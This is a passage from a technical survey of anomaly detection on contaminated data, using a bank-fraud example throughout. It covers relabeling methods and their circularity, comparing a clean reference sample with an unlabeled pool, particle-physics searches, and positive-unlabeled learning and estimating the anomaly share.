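However, a rank correlation is not by definition equal to the anomaly share. Liu and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between the two on sets of photographs, and they call the method heuristic. More generally, any single pool is consistent with π = 0, because the whole mixture P could be the normal distribution. An estimate from one pool therefore always relies on an assumption about what anomalies look like, whereas a clean reference sample can be compared with the pool.

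### The circularity objection

The main objection to all these methods is that they are circular, because a model distorted by anomalies in its training data is used to identify those anomalies. Anomalies that the model has learned to represent as normal get low anomaly scores. The next round of training then treats them as normal, which lowers their scores further.

Wu and colleagues show why neural networks are vulnerable to anomalies hidden in their training data. When training takes small steps, an example's final anomaly score is roughly its initial score minus its total similarity to the training examples. Two examples are similar in this sense if training on one also lowers the score of the other. An anomaly that is similar to hidden anomalies in the training set therefore gets a lower score.

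They also prove a bound on the damage from blind training. They define discriminating power as the average log-probability that a model gives to normal examples minus the average that it gives to anomalies. For a model flexible enough to learn the contaminated mixture exactly, the loss of discriminating power is at least

C₀ − C₁ · KL(P0‖P1) · (π − (1 + ε))²,

where C₀, C₁ and ε are positive constants and KL(P0‖P1) measures how much the normal and anomalous distributions differ. This quantity rises fastest when π is near zero, so the first few percent of contamination matter most. Since the theorem doesn't give values for the constants, it can't tell a bank how much its own detector has lost.

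The bound shows that contamination shrinks the gap between normal and anomalous examples, but a smaller gap does not by itself make the first labels wrong. Suppose that 1% of honest payments and 90% of frauds are odd in some way, and the rest are ordinary. A model of clean data has a discriminating power of 4.09, which falls to 3.16 at 2% contamination and 1.97 at 10%. But odd payments still get higher anomaly scores than ordinary ones until contamination passes 55%. Refine and LOE use only the order of the scores, so at 10% they would still pick out the odd payments.

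The objection is therefore strongest when the order is wrong from the start, as with the groceries bought on a stolen card. Defenders of these methods can reply that a network usually fits normal examples first, because there are more of them, so a short warm-up ends before the network has learned to fit many anomalies. This is plausible when anomalies are rare and varied, but much less so when they are common or nearly identical.

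Qiu and colleagues' results support both sides. Relabeling improved the detector on most of their data, so the first ranking was evidently good enough there. But on the video data, wrong labels did more harm than no labels, as the objection predicts. Doubling the contamination from 10% to 20% lowered AUROC by 0.227 with hard labels, compared with 0.092 with blind training.

A set of scanned digits, one of the 30 tables, is an even clearer case. Soft labels had an average F1 score of 0.591 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.482. F1 scores lie between 0 and 1, so a spread that large means nearly every run ended close to 0 or 1, probably three near 1 and two near 0. The runs differed only in the network's starting parameters and the random split of the data, so the labels the procedure confirmed seem to have depended largely on where it started.

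The first ranking can be worse than random. Patra and Ben Taieb tested PatchCore, which stores features of its training images and compares new images with them, on ViSA, a set of product photographs. With 10% contamination, its AUROC was 0.272. The test images included the same defective products that had contaminated the training set, so PatchCore had presumably stored features of many of the images it was supposed to flag. A procedure that took its first labels from such a detector would mostly remove good products.

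### Leaving an example out

Scoring each example with models that were not trained on it can reduce the circularity of training a detector while guessing which examples are anomalous. *A Generic Machine Learning Framework for Fully-Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Ulmer, Zgraggen and Goren Huber, 2023) trains many copies of a model on overlapping parts of the pool. Each example's score is its average error in the models trained without it minus its average error in the models trained with it.

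A normal example resembles many others, so leaving it out of training changes its error little. An anomaly that a model has learned to fit may have a low error in that model but a high error in models trained without it. Refine can miss such an anomaly because of its low error, but here the low error widens the gap between the two and makes the anomaly easier to detect. The method also needs only one round and no value for π, although the bank would still have to choose a threshold before removing anything.

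Ulmer and colleagues tested this on sound recordings of industrial machines, joined into a long sequence in which a machine breaks down and then recovers. They measured average precision, which is essentially the AUPRC of the previous section. On pumps with 12% contamination and moderate background noise, a simple reconstruction model scored 0.71 with blind training, 0.84 with clean training and 0.99 with the new score. On valves with 11% contamination, it scored 0.20, 0.24 and 0.47, respectively. These results measure how well each method separates normal from faulty recordings within the pool. Ulmer and colleagues did not then train a detector on the cleaned data.

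The method works only if leaving out an anomaly also leaves out most of the anomalies like it. The experiment trained each model on 200 consecutive recordings, and the faults also came in consecutive stretches, so many models had few or no faults in their training data. If near-identical frauds were scattered through a bank's log, almost every part of the log would contain some. A model's error on a fraud would then be low whether or not its training data included that payment, and the fraud's score would look normal.

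A second experiment used simulated aircraft engines that wear out, with only about 20% of the data from fully healthy operation. For one engine, the score differed from the engine's true condition by an average of 0.38 with blind training and 0.04 with the new score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the errors of all the models also gave 0.04, so subtracting one error from the other did not improve the result. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the new score and the simple average both worked because worn engines behaved much like healthy ones until near the end, so most of the data still followed a fairly consistent pattern.

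### Bringing in outside evidence

Other methods add information from outside the pool. Patra and Ben Taieb's method, EPHAD, adjusts a detector after training, without using its training data or an estimate of π. It needs an evidence function T(x) that is higher for examples more likely to be normal. For photographs, Patra and Ben Taieb compute T(x) with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, by measuring how much better an image fits descriptions such as "flawless" than descriptions such as "damaged".

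If f(x) is the density the detector learned from contaminated data, the adjusted density is proportional to f(x) · exp(T(x)/β). For a detector that produces scores, this means adding T(x)/β to its normality score. The evidence T(x) dominates when β is small and has almost no effect when β is large.

Patra and Ben Taieb prove that the adjustment brings the density closer to that of normal data exactly when the average of T(x)/β over normal examples exceeds log Z, where Z is the average of exp(T(x)/β) over the contaminated density. Suppose that π is 10% and that T equals 1 for 80% of normal examples and 20% of anomalies, and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.5, their default, the average over normal examples is 1.6 and log Z is 1.75, so the adjustment makes the density worse even though the evidence is informative. At β = 5, the values are 0.160 and 0.152, so the adjustment helps slightly. A closer density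 should usually improve detection, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

The experiments, with 10% contamination, show both outcomes:

- On CIFAR-10, EPHAD raised the AUROC of a detector called CFLOW from 0.655 to 0.974. CLIP alone reached 0.986, so the improvement came from CLIP and the contaminated detector only held it back.
- On MVTec, CFLOW scored 0.876 and CLIP 0.863. Together they reached 0.880, or 0.898 when the method chose β automatically, so each contributed something.
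- On Real-IAD, a large set of industrial photographs, another detector fell from 0.891 to 0.694 after the adjustment, because CLIP alone scored only 0.657. Choosing β automatically raised this only to 0.728.

EPHAD can therefore correct a detector that has learned to treat anomalies as normal, but only with evidence that distinguishes those anomalies from normal examples. Without labels, a user may not know whether the evidence or the detector is better.

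A few confirmed anomalies can also provide outside information. Wu and colleagues train on the contaminated set as usual but subtract a multiple of the loss on a small set of labeled anomalies, which raises the anomaly scores of similar examples. In a test on heartbeat recordings, they mixed 100 unlabeled anomalies into 2,500 normal recordings. With 20 labeled anomalies, the method raised AUPRC from 0.867 to 0.980. The labeled anomalies have to resemble those the detector should find, and if they also resemble normal examples, the method produces false alarms.

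Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT*, use labels to decide which training examples to relabel. They first train a model on the contaminated data. For each training example, they then estimate how the model's loss on a separate validation set would change if that example had less weight. They calculate this estimate, called an influence score, from the slopes of the loss, which avoids retraining the model for every example. If giving a supposedly normal example less weight would reduce the validation loss, they relabel it as an anomaly.

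Relabeling an example reverses its effect on the model, whereas dropping it only removes that effect. For the loss that Zhou and colleagues use, the predicted improvement from relabeling is therefore twice as large. This prediction is an approximation for small changes. It also concerns only the validation set, so it doesn't show that every relabeled example is an anomaly, since a legitimate but misleading payment could also have a harmful influence.

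The main experiments on IMPACT used eight sets of time series with 2% contamination and ten labeled anomalies of each kind. IMPACT had the highest AUROC on all eight. It scored 0.829 on recordings of epileptic seizures, where the next best method scored 0.787, but only 0.592 on one difficult collection, where the next best scored 0.556. IMPACT also generates artificial anomalies for training, so relabeling alone may not explain these gains.

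Influence scores reduce the circularity because the validation set, rather than the first model's ranking, determines which examples look harmful. The validation labels must be correct, and the validation set must contain anomalies that resemble the hidden ones. Many organizations have no such anomalies but can confirm that some examples are normal. Wu and colleagues note that adding confirmed normal examples to training lowers the scores of normal inputs but can't raise the scores of anomalies. Confirmed normal examples are more useful as a separate sample to compare with the pool.

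## Comparing a clean reference sample with an unlabeled pool

An investigator who has checked a thousand random payments and kept the honest ones as a reference sample can compare them with the rest of the log, her unlabeled pool. In *Novelty detection*, Scott and Blanchard (2009) proposed training an ordinary two-class classifier to distinguish reference examples from pool examples and using its output as the anomaly score.

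With enough data, a classifier trained to separate the clean reference sample from the unlabeled pool ranks payments exactly as the best possible classifier trained on labeled frauds would. This holds even though most payments in the pool are honest, so the classifier is mostly learning to separate honest payments from other honest payments.

### Why the ranking comes out right

Write h0 for the density of normal examples, h1 for the density of anomalous ones and hX for the density of the pool. The contamination model says that

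hX(x) = (1 − π)h0(x) + πh1(x).

Dividing both sides by h0(x) gives

hX(x)/h0(x) = (1 − π) + π · h1(x)/h0(x).

The ratio h1/h0 on the right is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an example is among anomalies than among normal examples. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the examples with the highest h1/h0 catches as many anomalies as any detector can at the same false alarm rate. The bank cannot estimate this ratio directly because it has no labeled frauds.

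The bank can estimate hX/h0 because it has a sample from each distribution. By the equation, hX/h0 equals π times h1/h0, plus a constant, so if π is above zero, both ratios put the payments in the same order. The value of π affects the size of the scores but not their order, so the bank doesn't need to know π to rank the payments.

A classifier trained on equal numbers of reference and pool examples estimates hX/(hX + h0), the probability that an example came from the pool. This probability rises with hX/h0, so it ranks examples in the same order. The bank doesn't need π to set the threshold either, because it can use reference payments held back from training.

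Blanchard and colleagues prove a version of this that doesn't need densities and applies to any reasonably rich family of detectors. Among detectors in the family with a false alarm rate of at most α, the one that flags the most of the pool also catches the most anomalies.

### What the argument needs

The pool must contain some anomalies. If π is zero, hX/h0 equals 1 everywhere, and the classifier can only learn accidental differences between the two samples.

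Normal examples must also have the same distribution in both samples, as they do when the investigator draws her payments at random. A later section covers cases where they don't.

Finally, the draws must be independent. If one honest customer made 500 small online purchases, the excess would look the same as the one from fraud in the first section's example. If the draws were independent, honest purchases would be extremely unlikely to produce such an excess.

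The argument doesn't require anomalies to be rare, scattered or unusual in appearance. Large batches of near-identical frauds, which are difficult for isolation forests and neighbor-based detectors, make this comparison easier because they produce a larger excess in one place.

### Low density as an assumption about anomalies

The usual detector flags examples where h0 is low, or equivalently where 1/h0 is high. Ranking examples by 1/h0 gives the same order as ranking them by h1/h0 only if h1 is constant. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this detector is therefore optimal if anomalies are spread uniformly over the region where normal examples occur. Most work on the subject makes this assumption without stating it.

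Suppose payments fall into three cells, A, B and C, and all the frauds are in B. With π at 10%, the distributions are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal payments | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Frauds | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pool | 0.45 | 0.505 | 0.045 |
| Pool divided by normal | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.90 |

The low-density detector flags cell C first, because only 5% of normal payments are there, and finds no fraud. The ratio is highest in cell B, which contains all the frauds. If the frauds had been spread equally over the three cells, C would have been the right choice, because it would have contained a third of the frauds and very few normal payments.

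"Low density" also depends on how the bank measures its data. *Relative Novelty Detection* (Smola, Song and Teo, 2009) makes this point and uses a second sample as the standard of comparison. Suppose 30% of payments are between $1 and $10 and 70% are between $10 and $100. Per dollar, the larger payments have the lower density because their range is ten times as wide. If the bank records the logarithm of the amount instead, the two ranges have equal width and the smaller payments have the lower density. A change of scale can therefore reverse the detector's ranking, but it leaves the ratio hX/h0 unchanged because it multiplies both densities at any point by the same factor.

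### Knowing that anomalies are present and knowing which they are

The ratio gives the best available ranking in the three-cell example, but the detector is still poor. Flagging B catches every fraud but also flags 45% of normal payments. Frauds make up 0.10 of the pool and B makes up 0.505, so only about 20% of the flagged payments are fraudulent.

If the bank can tolerate a false alarm rate of only 5%, the best it can do is flag a random ninth of the payments in B. It then catches a ninth of the frauds, and 80% of its alarms are still false. More data would not help, because nothing in the data distinguishes a fraud in B from an honest payment in B. The bank would need another feature, such as the time of day or the customer's device.

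The same data can still show clearly that fraud is present. With 10,000 payments in each sample, the bank would expect about 4,500 reference payments and 5,050 pool payments in B. The difference of 550 is nearly eight times its standard deviation of about 70.

Blanchard and colleagues turn this into a general test. They search a family of detectors for one that flags a larger fraction of the pool than of the reference set, by a margin that allows for chance and for the number of detectors searched. If they find one and the premises hold, the pool contains anomalies. Failing to find one doesn't show that the pool is clean, since anomalies can be too rare or too similar to normal examples to produce a clear difference.

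Statisticians have worked out how much the two goals can differ in a simple model, where the scores of normal examples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of anomalies have a higher mean. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) simulated a million scores, of which one in a thousand came from an anomaly, and the anomalies' scores had a mean of 2. The paper's test, Higher Criticism, counts the scores that pass a threshold, subtracts the number expected from normal data alone, and divides by the chance variation in that count. It repeats this for many thresholds and takes the largest result. In 100 repetitions of the simulation, the results with anomalies were well separated from those without.

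However, identifying the individual anomalies in this example is nearly impossible. About 233 normal examples and 67 anomalies would score above 3.5. The excess of 67 is more than four times the typical chance variation, so it is good evidence that anomalies are present. But someone who flagged all 300 examples would be wrong about 78% of the time and would miss 93% of the anomalies.

*Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) shows when each goal is possible as the number of examples grows. For a million examples with one anomaly in a thousand, its formulas imply that identification requires a shift of about 3.7 standard deviations. With a smaller shift, no method makes appreciably fewer total mistakes (misses plus false alarms) than flagging nothing. Identifying every anomaly with no false alarms requires a shift of about 9 standard deviations. These figures are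 approximate because they apply a theory about very large samples to a finite one.

The theory also assumes that the distribution of normal scores is known exactly. A bank would have to estimate it from its reference set, which makes both goals harder.

### How much data rare anomalies require

If π is 1% instead of 10% in the three-cell example, the share of pool payments in B falls from 50.5% to 45.55%. With 10,000 payments in each sample, the expected excess is 55, which is less than the standard deviation of 70. With anomalies ten times as rare, the bank would need a hundred times as much data, or a million payments in each sample, to make the excess as clear as it was at 10%.

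Blanchard and colleagues give a general bound with the same pattern. Let α be the highest false alarm rate that the bank will accept, and suppose the detector's actual rate is at most α + ε. Then

excess miss rate ≤ (1/π) · [excess unflagged share of the pool + (1 − π)ε].

"Excess" here means the difference from the best detector in the family with a false alarm rate of at most α. The miss rate is the fraction of anomalies the detector fails to flag. The factor 1/π appears because anomalies make up only a fraction π of the pool, so missing many more of them hardly changes how much of the pool the detector flags.

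Suppose π is 1% and the detector leaves 0.2 percentage points more of the pool unflagged than the best detector would. The difference would be barely noticeable in training, but the detector could miss up to 20 percentage points more of the frauds. If its false alarm rate is also 0.1 points above the limit, that bound rises by another 9.9 points. With π at 50%, the same two errors would raise the miss rate by at most half a percentage point.

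These errors shrink as the samples grow. For m reference examples and n pool examples, the second bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess miss rate ≤ (c/π) · (ε_m + ε_n), where ε_k = √((V log k − log δ)/k).

Here c is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the family of detectors is. It is the largest number of examples that the family can split into flagged and unflagged in every possible way.

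The errors depend on the size of both samples, so a huge pool cannot make up for a small reference set. They shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so going from 10% to 1% anomalies again requires about a hundred times as many examples in both samples. The bound is also very cautious. For V = 10, c = 1 and 95% confidence, guaranteeing an excess miss rate of at most ten percentage points at π = 1% would take over 800 million examples in each sample. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds tend to be too loose for practical use.

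In general, a better proof could not remove the square root. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, studied how to catch as much of one class as possible while limiting false alarms on another. They proved that for most families of detectors, including all those with V of at least 3, no method can guarantee a faster rate for every pair of distributions.

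This is a worst case, and some anomalies are much easier to find. If frauds fell in a fourth cell that normal payments never enter, a few of them would be enough to detect the fraud. The hundredfold increase applies to anomalies that fall among normal examples, where a low-density detector cannot find them.

### Experiments with known labels

Blanchard and colleagues tested the method on 18 standard data sets, each with two labeled classes. They treated one class as normal and the other as anomalous, and varied the anomaly share of the pool. The low-density detector and the ratio detector used the same kind of density estimate, so they differed mainly in whether they used the pool. They measured AUROC on separate data. The table shows four of the data sets.

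| Data | Variables | Low density | Ratio, π = 50% | Ratio, π = 20% | Ratio, π = 10% | Ratio, π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 2 | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.540 |
| Heart | 13 | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.506 |
| Waveform | 21 | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.801 | 0.487 |
| Splice | 60 | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.523 |

When anomalies made up 50% of the pool, the ratio detector beat the low-density detector on 14 of the 18 data sets. At 20% it won on only eight, and at 10% on seven. With no anomalies in the pool, it performed close to chance, as the theory predicts.

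These results are a serious practical limitation, since 10% is a high anomaly share for most applications. However, the pools were small, and some contained fewer than ten anomalies (about three in the heart pool at 10%). A bank with a log of millions of payments would be in a better position, although its anomaly share would probably be much lower.

The ratio detector did best on data with many variables, and all eight of its wins at 20% were on data sets with at least 18. On the splice data, the low-density detector did worse than guessing, so anomalies there tended to fall where normal examples were common. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the assumption that anomalies are spread uniformly becomes less accurate as the number of variables grows.

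They also tested a hybrid that adds artificial examples, spread uniformly over the space, to the pool. If the pool contains no real anomalies, only the artificial ones distinguish it from the reference set, and the classifier learns to flag points in low-density regions. If the pool contains many real anomalies, they outweigh the artificial ones. The version that added one artificial example for every two examples in the pool had the best average rank at both 10% and 20%.

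The hybrid is a sensible default when you don't know whether the pool contains anomalies, but it brings back some of the assumption that the ratio was meant to avoid. On the splice data at 10%, the hybrid scored 0.584, lower than the plain ratio's 0.630.

### When the reference set is contaminated too

The investigator may overlook some frauds when she checks her thousand payments. The ranking still holds as long as the reference set has a smaller share of anomalies than the pool. *Classification without labels* (Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler, 2017) proved this for physics data, where researchers often have two mixtures of the same two kinds of event but no pure sample of either kind.

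Let π₀ be the anomaly share of the reference set and L the likelihood ratio h1/h0. The density of the pool divided by the density of the reference set is then

(1 − π + πL) / (1 − π₀ + π₀L).

This ratio increases with L whenever π is greater than π₀, so it still ranks examples correctly. In the three-cell example, a reference set with 2% fraud would change the ratios from 0.90, 1.12 and 0.90 to 0.92, 1.10 and 0.92. B still has the highest ratio, but by a smaller margin, so the bank would need more data to detect the difference. If the two shares were equal, the ratio would be 1 everywhere. If the reference set had the larger share, the order would be reversed.

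Undiscovered frauds in the reference set still distort the threshold, as they do for other detectors. Metodiev and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates on two smaller samples with known anomaly shares to set the threshold correctly. The fraction flagged in each sample gives one equation, and the two equations determine the false alarm rate and the fraction of anomalies caught.

### Searching for unknown particles

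Physicists use this method to look for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. The collider produces enormous numbers of collisions, and a new particle might appear in a tiny fraction of them. Theorists have proposed too many particles to search for each one separately, so a method that needs no examples of the anomaly is attractive.

Collins, Howe and Nachman (2018), in *Anomaly Detection for Resonant New Physics with Machine Learning*, designed such a search for a heavy particle that decays into two jets, which are narrow sprays of other particles. Physicists can calculate a combined mass from the two jets. In ordinary collisions the number of events falls smoothly as this mass increases, whereas a new particle would add a bump near its own mass. The search works as follows:

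1. Choose a window of masses where the particle might be. Events in the window are the pool, and events with slightly lower or higher masses are the reference set.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two apart using other properties of the jets, such as how many separate prongs each one has, but not the combined mass.
3. Keep only the events that the classifier rates as most typical of the window, both inside and outside it.
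4. Fit a smooth curve to the number of remaining events outside the window, and check whether the window contains more events than the curve predicts.
5. Move the window and repeat.

A classifier can memorize accidental features of its training events and so create a false bump. Collins and colleagues therefore split the data into parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the others.

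They tested the design on simulated collisions with a new particle added. The particle produced roughly 500 events in the window, or 0.64% of the 79,000 ordinary events there. This is an excess of 1.8 standard deviations (1.8σ), which physicists would ignore. After the classifier kept the top 0.2% of events, the excess rose to 7σ, well above the 5σ that physicists conventionally require for a discovery. Without the added particle, the search produced no significant bump.

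The method has also found a known particle in real data. In *Isolating Unisolated Upsilons with Anomaly Detection in CMS Open Data*, Gambhir, Mastandrea and colleagues (2025) looked for the Upsilon, a particle that can decay into two muons, in collisions where other particles surround the muons and make the Upsilon hard to see. The mass alone gave an excess of 1.6σ. Selecting events on the best single additional property raised this to 4.1σ, and the classifier-based method raised it to 6.4σ. They found no significant excess when they applied the same procedure to pairs of muons with equal electric charge, which an Upsilon cannot produce. However, they chose the classifier's input properties partly because these worked well for the Upsilon, which nobody could do for an unknown particle.

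Searches have so far found no new particles. The ATLAS Collaboration, which runs one of the collider's large detectors, reported a largest excess of only 1.26σ in *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (2025). In *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, Vami (2026) reports that five methods found no excess above 3σ at CMS, another large detector. In simulations, all five were more sensitive than a search using only the mass but less sensitive than one designed for the specific particle.

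The ATLAS search also shows that it can take a lot of work to ensure the reference sample and the pool share the same normal distribution. Some properties of ordinary jets change with the combined mass, so a classifier could distinguish events in the window from neighboring events even if the window contained no new particle. ATLAS used two methods to estimate what ordinary events in the window should look like, and trained the classifier against those estimates instead of the neighboring events. It then ran the whole analysis on test data made to resemble ordinary collisions. The lowest of the eight mass windows failed these checks, so ATLAS left it out of the results.

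Physicists can claim a discovery without knowing which individual collisions produced the new particle. In *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025), the CMS Collaboration uses classifiers only to select events, then tests for a signal with a separate fit to the masses of those events. CMS tried the approach on the top quark, a known particle, without labels. The selected events had an excess at a jet mass of about 173 GeV, contained a b quark and had three prongs, as expected for a top quark.

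A bank could study its excess in the same way and might learn that the fraud involves small online purchases from one kind of shop. It would still have to decide which of those purchases to block.

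## Positive-unlabeled learning and the share of anomalies in the pool

To decide whether to block a small online purchase, the bank needs to know how likely it is to be fraudulent. Comparing the pool with a clean reference sample ranks payments correctly for any π, but the probability of fraud does depend on π. For a payment x from the pool, it is

Pr(fraud | x) = 1 − (1 − π) · h0(x)/hX(x).

In cell B of the three-cell example, the pool-to-normal ratio is 1.12, so a payment there has a 20% chance of being fraudulent if π is 10% and a 38% chance if π is 30%.

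Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a two-class classifier from labeled examples of one class and an unlabeled mixture of both. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) gives the example of medical records, which list a patient's diagnosed diseases but usually not the ones the patient doesn't have. A record that doesn't mention diabetes may belong to a patient without the disease or to one whose diabetes is undiagnosed.

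### Which class is positive

Researchers call the labeled class "positive" whatever it contains, which causes confusion in anomaly detection. The positive class is the normal one if the bank has a set of checked honest payments, and the anomalous one if it has a few confirmed frauds. Blanchard and colleagues, whose labeled examples are normal, say they tend to think of these examples as negative.

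Most PU methods require the "class prior", which is the share of positive examples in the pool. This is 1 − π if the labeled examples are normal and π if they are anomalies. If 2% of payments are fraudulent, a bank that mixed up the two conventions would set the prior as if 98% were fraudulent.

### Selected completely at random

Suppose the bank's labels are fraud reports from customers. The simplest approach is to train a classifier to separate reported payments from unreported ones, as if all the unreported ones were legitimate. Its output estimates the probability that a payment has been reported, which is lower than the probability that it is fraudulent.

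Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed how to correct this in *Learning classifiers from only positive and unlabeled data* (2008). They assume that the labeled examples are a random selection of the positive ones, an assumption now known as "selected completely at random", or SCAR. Every fraud then has the same chance c of being reported, whatever it looks like, so

Pr(reported | x) = c · Pr(fraud | x).

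Dividing the classifier's output by c, the share of frauds that customers report, gives the probability of fraud. If customers report a quarter of all frauds and the classifier gives a payment a 10% chance of being reported, the payment has a 40% chance of being fraudulent. The bank can calculate c if it knows π, the share of all payments that are fraudulent. If 0.5% of all payments are reported frauds and π is 2%, c is one quarter.

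SCAR is often unrealistic. For example, customers are more likely to notice $900 of jewelry on their statement than $9 of groceries. Bekker and Davis describe a weaker assumption, "selected at random", under which the chance of a label may depend on an example's features. Despite the name, the selection can be heavily biased. A bank can correct for this bias if it knows how reporting depends on the amount, but otherwise it needs a further assumption.

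One such assumption is that the more a positive example resembles negative ones, the less likely it is to be labeled. This is plausible for fraud. Under this assumption, the simple classifier still gives higher outputs to payments that are more likely to be fraudulent, but dividing those outputs by a single c no longer gives correct probabilities. A later section on distribution shift covers other differences between labeled and unlabeled positives, such as those in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026).

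### Looking for reliable negatives

Many PU methods first search the pool for examples that almost certainly belong to the unlabeled class, then train an ordinary classifier on them. In one technique, the bank would hide some of its checked honest payments in the pool as "spies" and train a classifier to separate the remaining checked payments from the pool. Any pool payment that looks less honest than every spy then counts as a reliable example of fraud.

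The spies show how the classifier scores honest payments when it treats them as part of the pool. But a single odd spy, such as the piano purchase, can lower the cutoff so far that hardly any frauds qualify, and having too few spies makes the cutoff unreliable. Blanchard and colleagues note that such methods tend to be sensitive to the first selection, much like the relabeling methods discussed earlier.

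### Measuring errors without labels for both classes

Other methods avoid deciding which pool examples are anomalies. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) starts from an estimate of a classifier's average error that needs labels for only one class.

Suppose the bank has a representative set of known frauds. Write A⁺ for a classifier's average loss on these frauds when "fraud" counts as the right answer, and N⁻ for its average loss on honest payments when "honest" is the right answer. The classifier's overall loss, or risk, is

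R = πA⁺ + (1 − π)N⁻.

The bank can't measure N⁻ because it has no payments labeled honest. But it can treat every pool payment as honest and measure the average loss, U⁻. It can do the same with the known frauds, which gives A⁻. Since the pool is a mixture of honest payments and frauds,

U⁻ = (1 − π)N⁻ + πA⁻.

Rearranging this gives (1 − π)N⁻ = U⁻ − πA⁻, and therefore

R = πA⁺ + U⁻ − πA⁻.

For example, suppose the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and π is 10%. A classifier that catches 80% of frauds and flags 5% of honest payments then flags 12.5% of the pool. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.125 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.065. This is the true error rate, made up of 2% from missed frauds and 4.5% from false alarms. If the labeled examples are honest payments instead, the same derivation works with the two classes exchanged.

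For a fixed classifier, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples. It can also be more accurate than an estimate from a small set of labeled honest payments. Kiryo and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of error bounds, which favors PU learning when

π/√(known frauds) + 1/√(pool size) < (1 − π)/√(labeled honest payments).

With 200 known frauds, a pool of a million payments and a π of 10%, the pool is as useful by this measure as more than 12,000 labeled honest payments. The comparison applies only to models that aren't too flexible, which rules out many neural networks.

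### When the estimated error goes below zero

A flexible network can memorize the known frauds, so that it flags every one of them and nothing in the pool. Then A⁺ is 0, A⁻ is 1 and U⁻ is 0, so the estimated error rate is −10%. But the network would miss every new fraud, so its true error rate is 10%.

The subtraction relies on the classifier scoring the frauds in the pool like the known ones, so it fails when a network has memorized the known ones. If the loss has no upper limit, the network can drive the estimate towards minus infinity by becoming ever more confident about the known frauds.

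Kiryo and colleagues' correction uses the fact that the average loss on honest payments can't be negative. They replace the estimate with

R = πA⁺ + max(0, U⁻ − πA⁻).

On its own, this formula still gives the network that memorized a lower estimated error (0) than the useful classifier (0.065). But when the difference U⁻ − πA⁻ for a small batch of data falls below a chosen tolerance, their training procedure changes the network in the direction that raises it again, which undoes some of the memorization.

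They tested this on handwritten digits, treating even digits as the positive class and training on 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled images. The network trained with the uncorrected estimate had a low error on new digits at first, but it ended with a higher error than a network trained on 100 labeled even and 50 labeled odd digits. The network trained with the corrected estimate had the lowest final error of the three. The correction makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow.

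### Why the data cannot reveal π

All of these formulas use π, which Kiryo and colleagues assume the user knows. Even with unlimited data, a bank could not calculate π by comparing a clean reference sample with the unlabeled sample unless it made a further assumption.

In the three-cell example, 10% of payments are frauds and all the frauds are in cell B. The pool would be identical if 40% of payments were frauds, with a quarter of the frauds in B and the rest spread over the cells in the same proportions as honest payments. Blanchard and colleagues point out that even π = 100% is possible, since the anomalous distribution could be the same as the pool's.

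However, some values of π are too small to fit the data. The probability of fraud can't be negative, so by the formula at the start of this section, 1 − π can't exceed the pool-to-reference ratio of any cell. In cells A and C the ratio is 0.90, so at least 10% of the pool must be fraudulent.

To get a single answer, researchers usually assume irreducibility, which means that the anomalous distribution P1 is not a mixture of the normal distribution P0 and some other distribution with any positive weight on P0. If this holds, π equals one minus the smallest ratio. The table compares the original frauds with frauds that partly imitate honest payments, with π at 10% in both cases.

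| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal payments | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Frauds only in B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pool | 0.45 | 0.505 | 0.045 |
| Pool divided by normal | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.90 |
| **Frauds in all cells** | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Pool | 0.47 | 0.475 | 0.055 |
| Pool divided by normal | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.10 |

When all the frauds are in B, the smallest ratio is 0.90, which gives the correct estimate of 10%. When there are frauds in every cell, the smallest ratio is 0.94 and the estimate is only 6%. In this second case, the share of frauds that fall in A is 40% of the share of honest payments that do, and this percentage is higher in B and C. The fraud distribution therefore contains the normal distribution with a weight of 40%, and the estimate misses that 40% of the frauds.

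Anomalies that resemble normal data are therefore undercounted, and if they were indistinguishable from it, the estimate would be zero. Underestimating π doesn't change the ranking of payments, but it makes the estimated probabilities of fraud too low. In cell C, an estimate of π = 6% implies that 15% of payments are fraudulent, when 18% are. In cell A, it implies that none are, when about 4% are.

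Bekker and Davis list stronger assumptions that make π easier to estimate. The strongest is that the two classes never overlap. A weaker one is that some recognizable group of examples belongs entirely to the labeled class. If the bank knew of a kind of payment that thieves never make, the ratio for that kind would be 1 − π. This holds for cells A and C when all the frauds are in B.

### Limits on π from finite samples

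In a real log, the smallest ratio over many small groups of payments is unreliable, because some groups will have a low ratio by chance. Blanchard and colleagues instead derive a lower limit from any detector:

π ≥ 1 − (unflagged share of the pool)/(unflagged share of normal examples).

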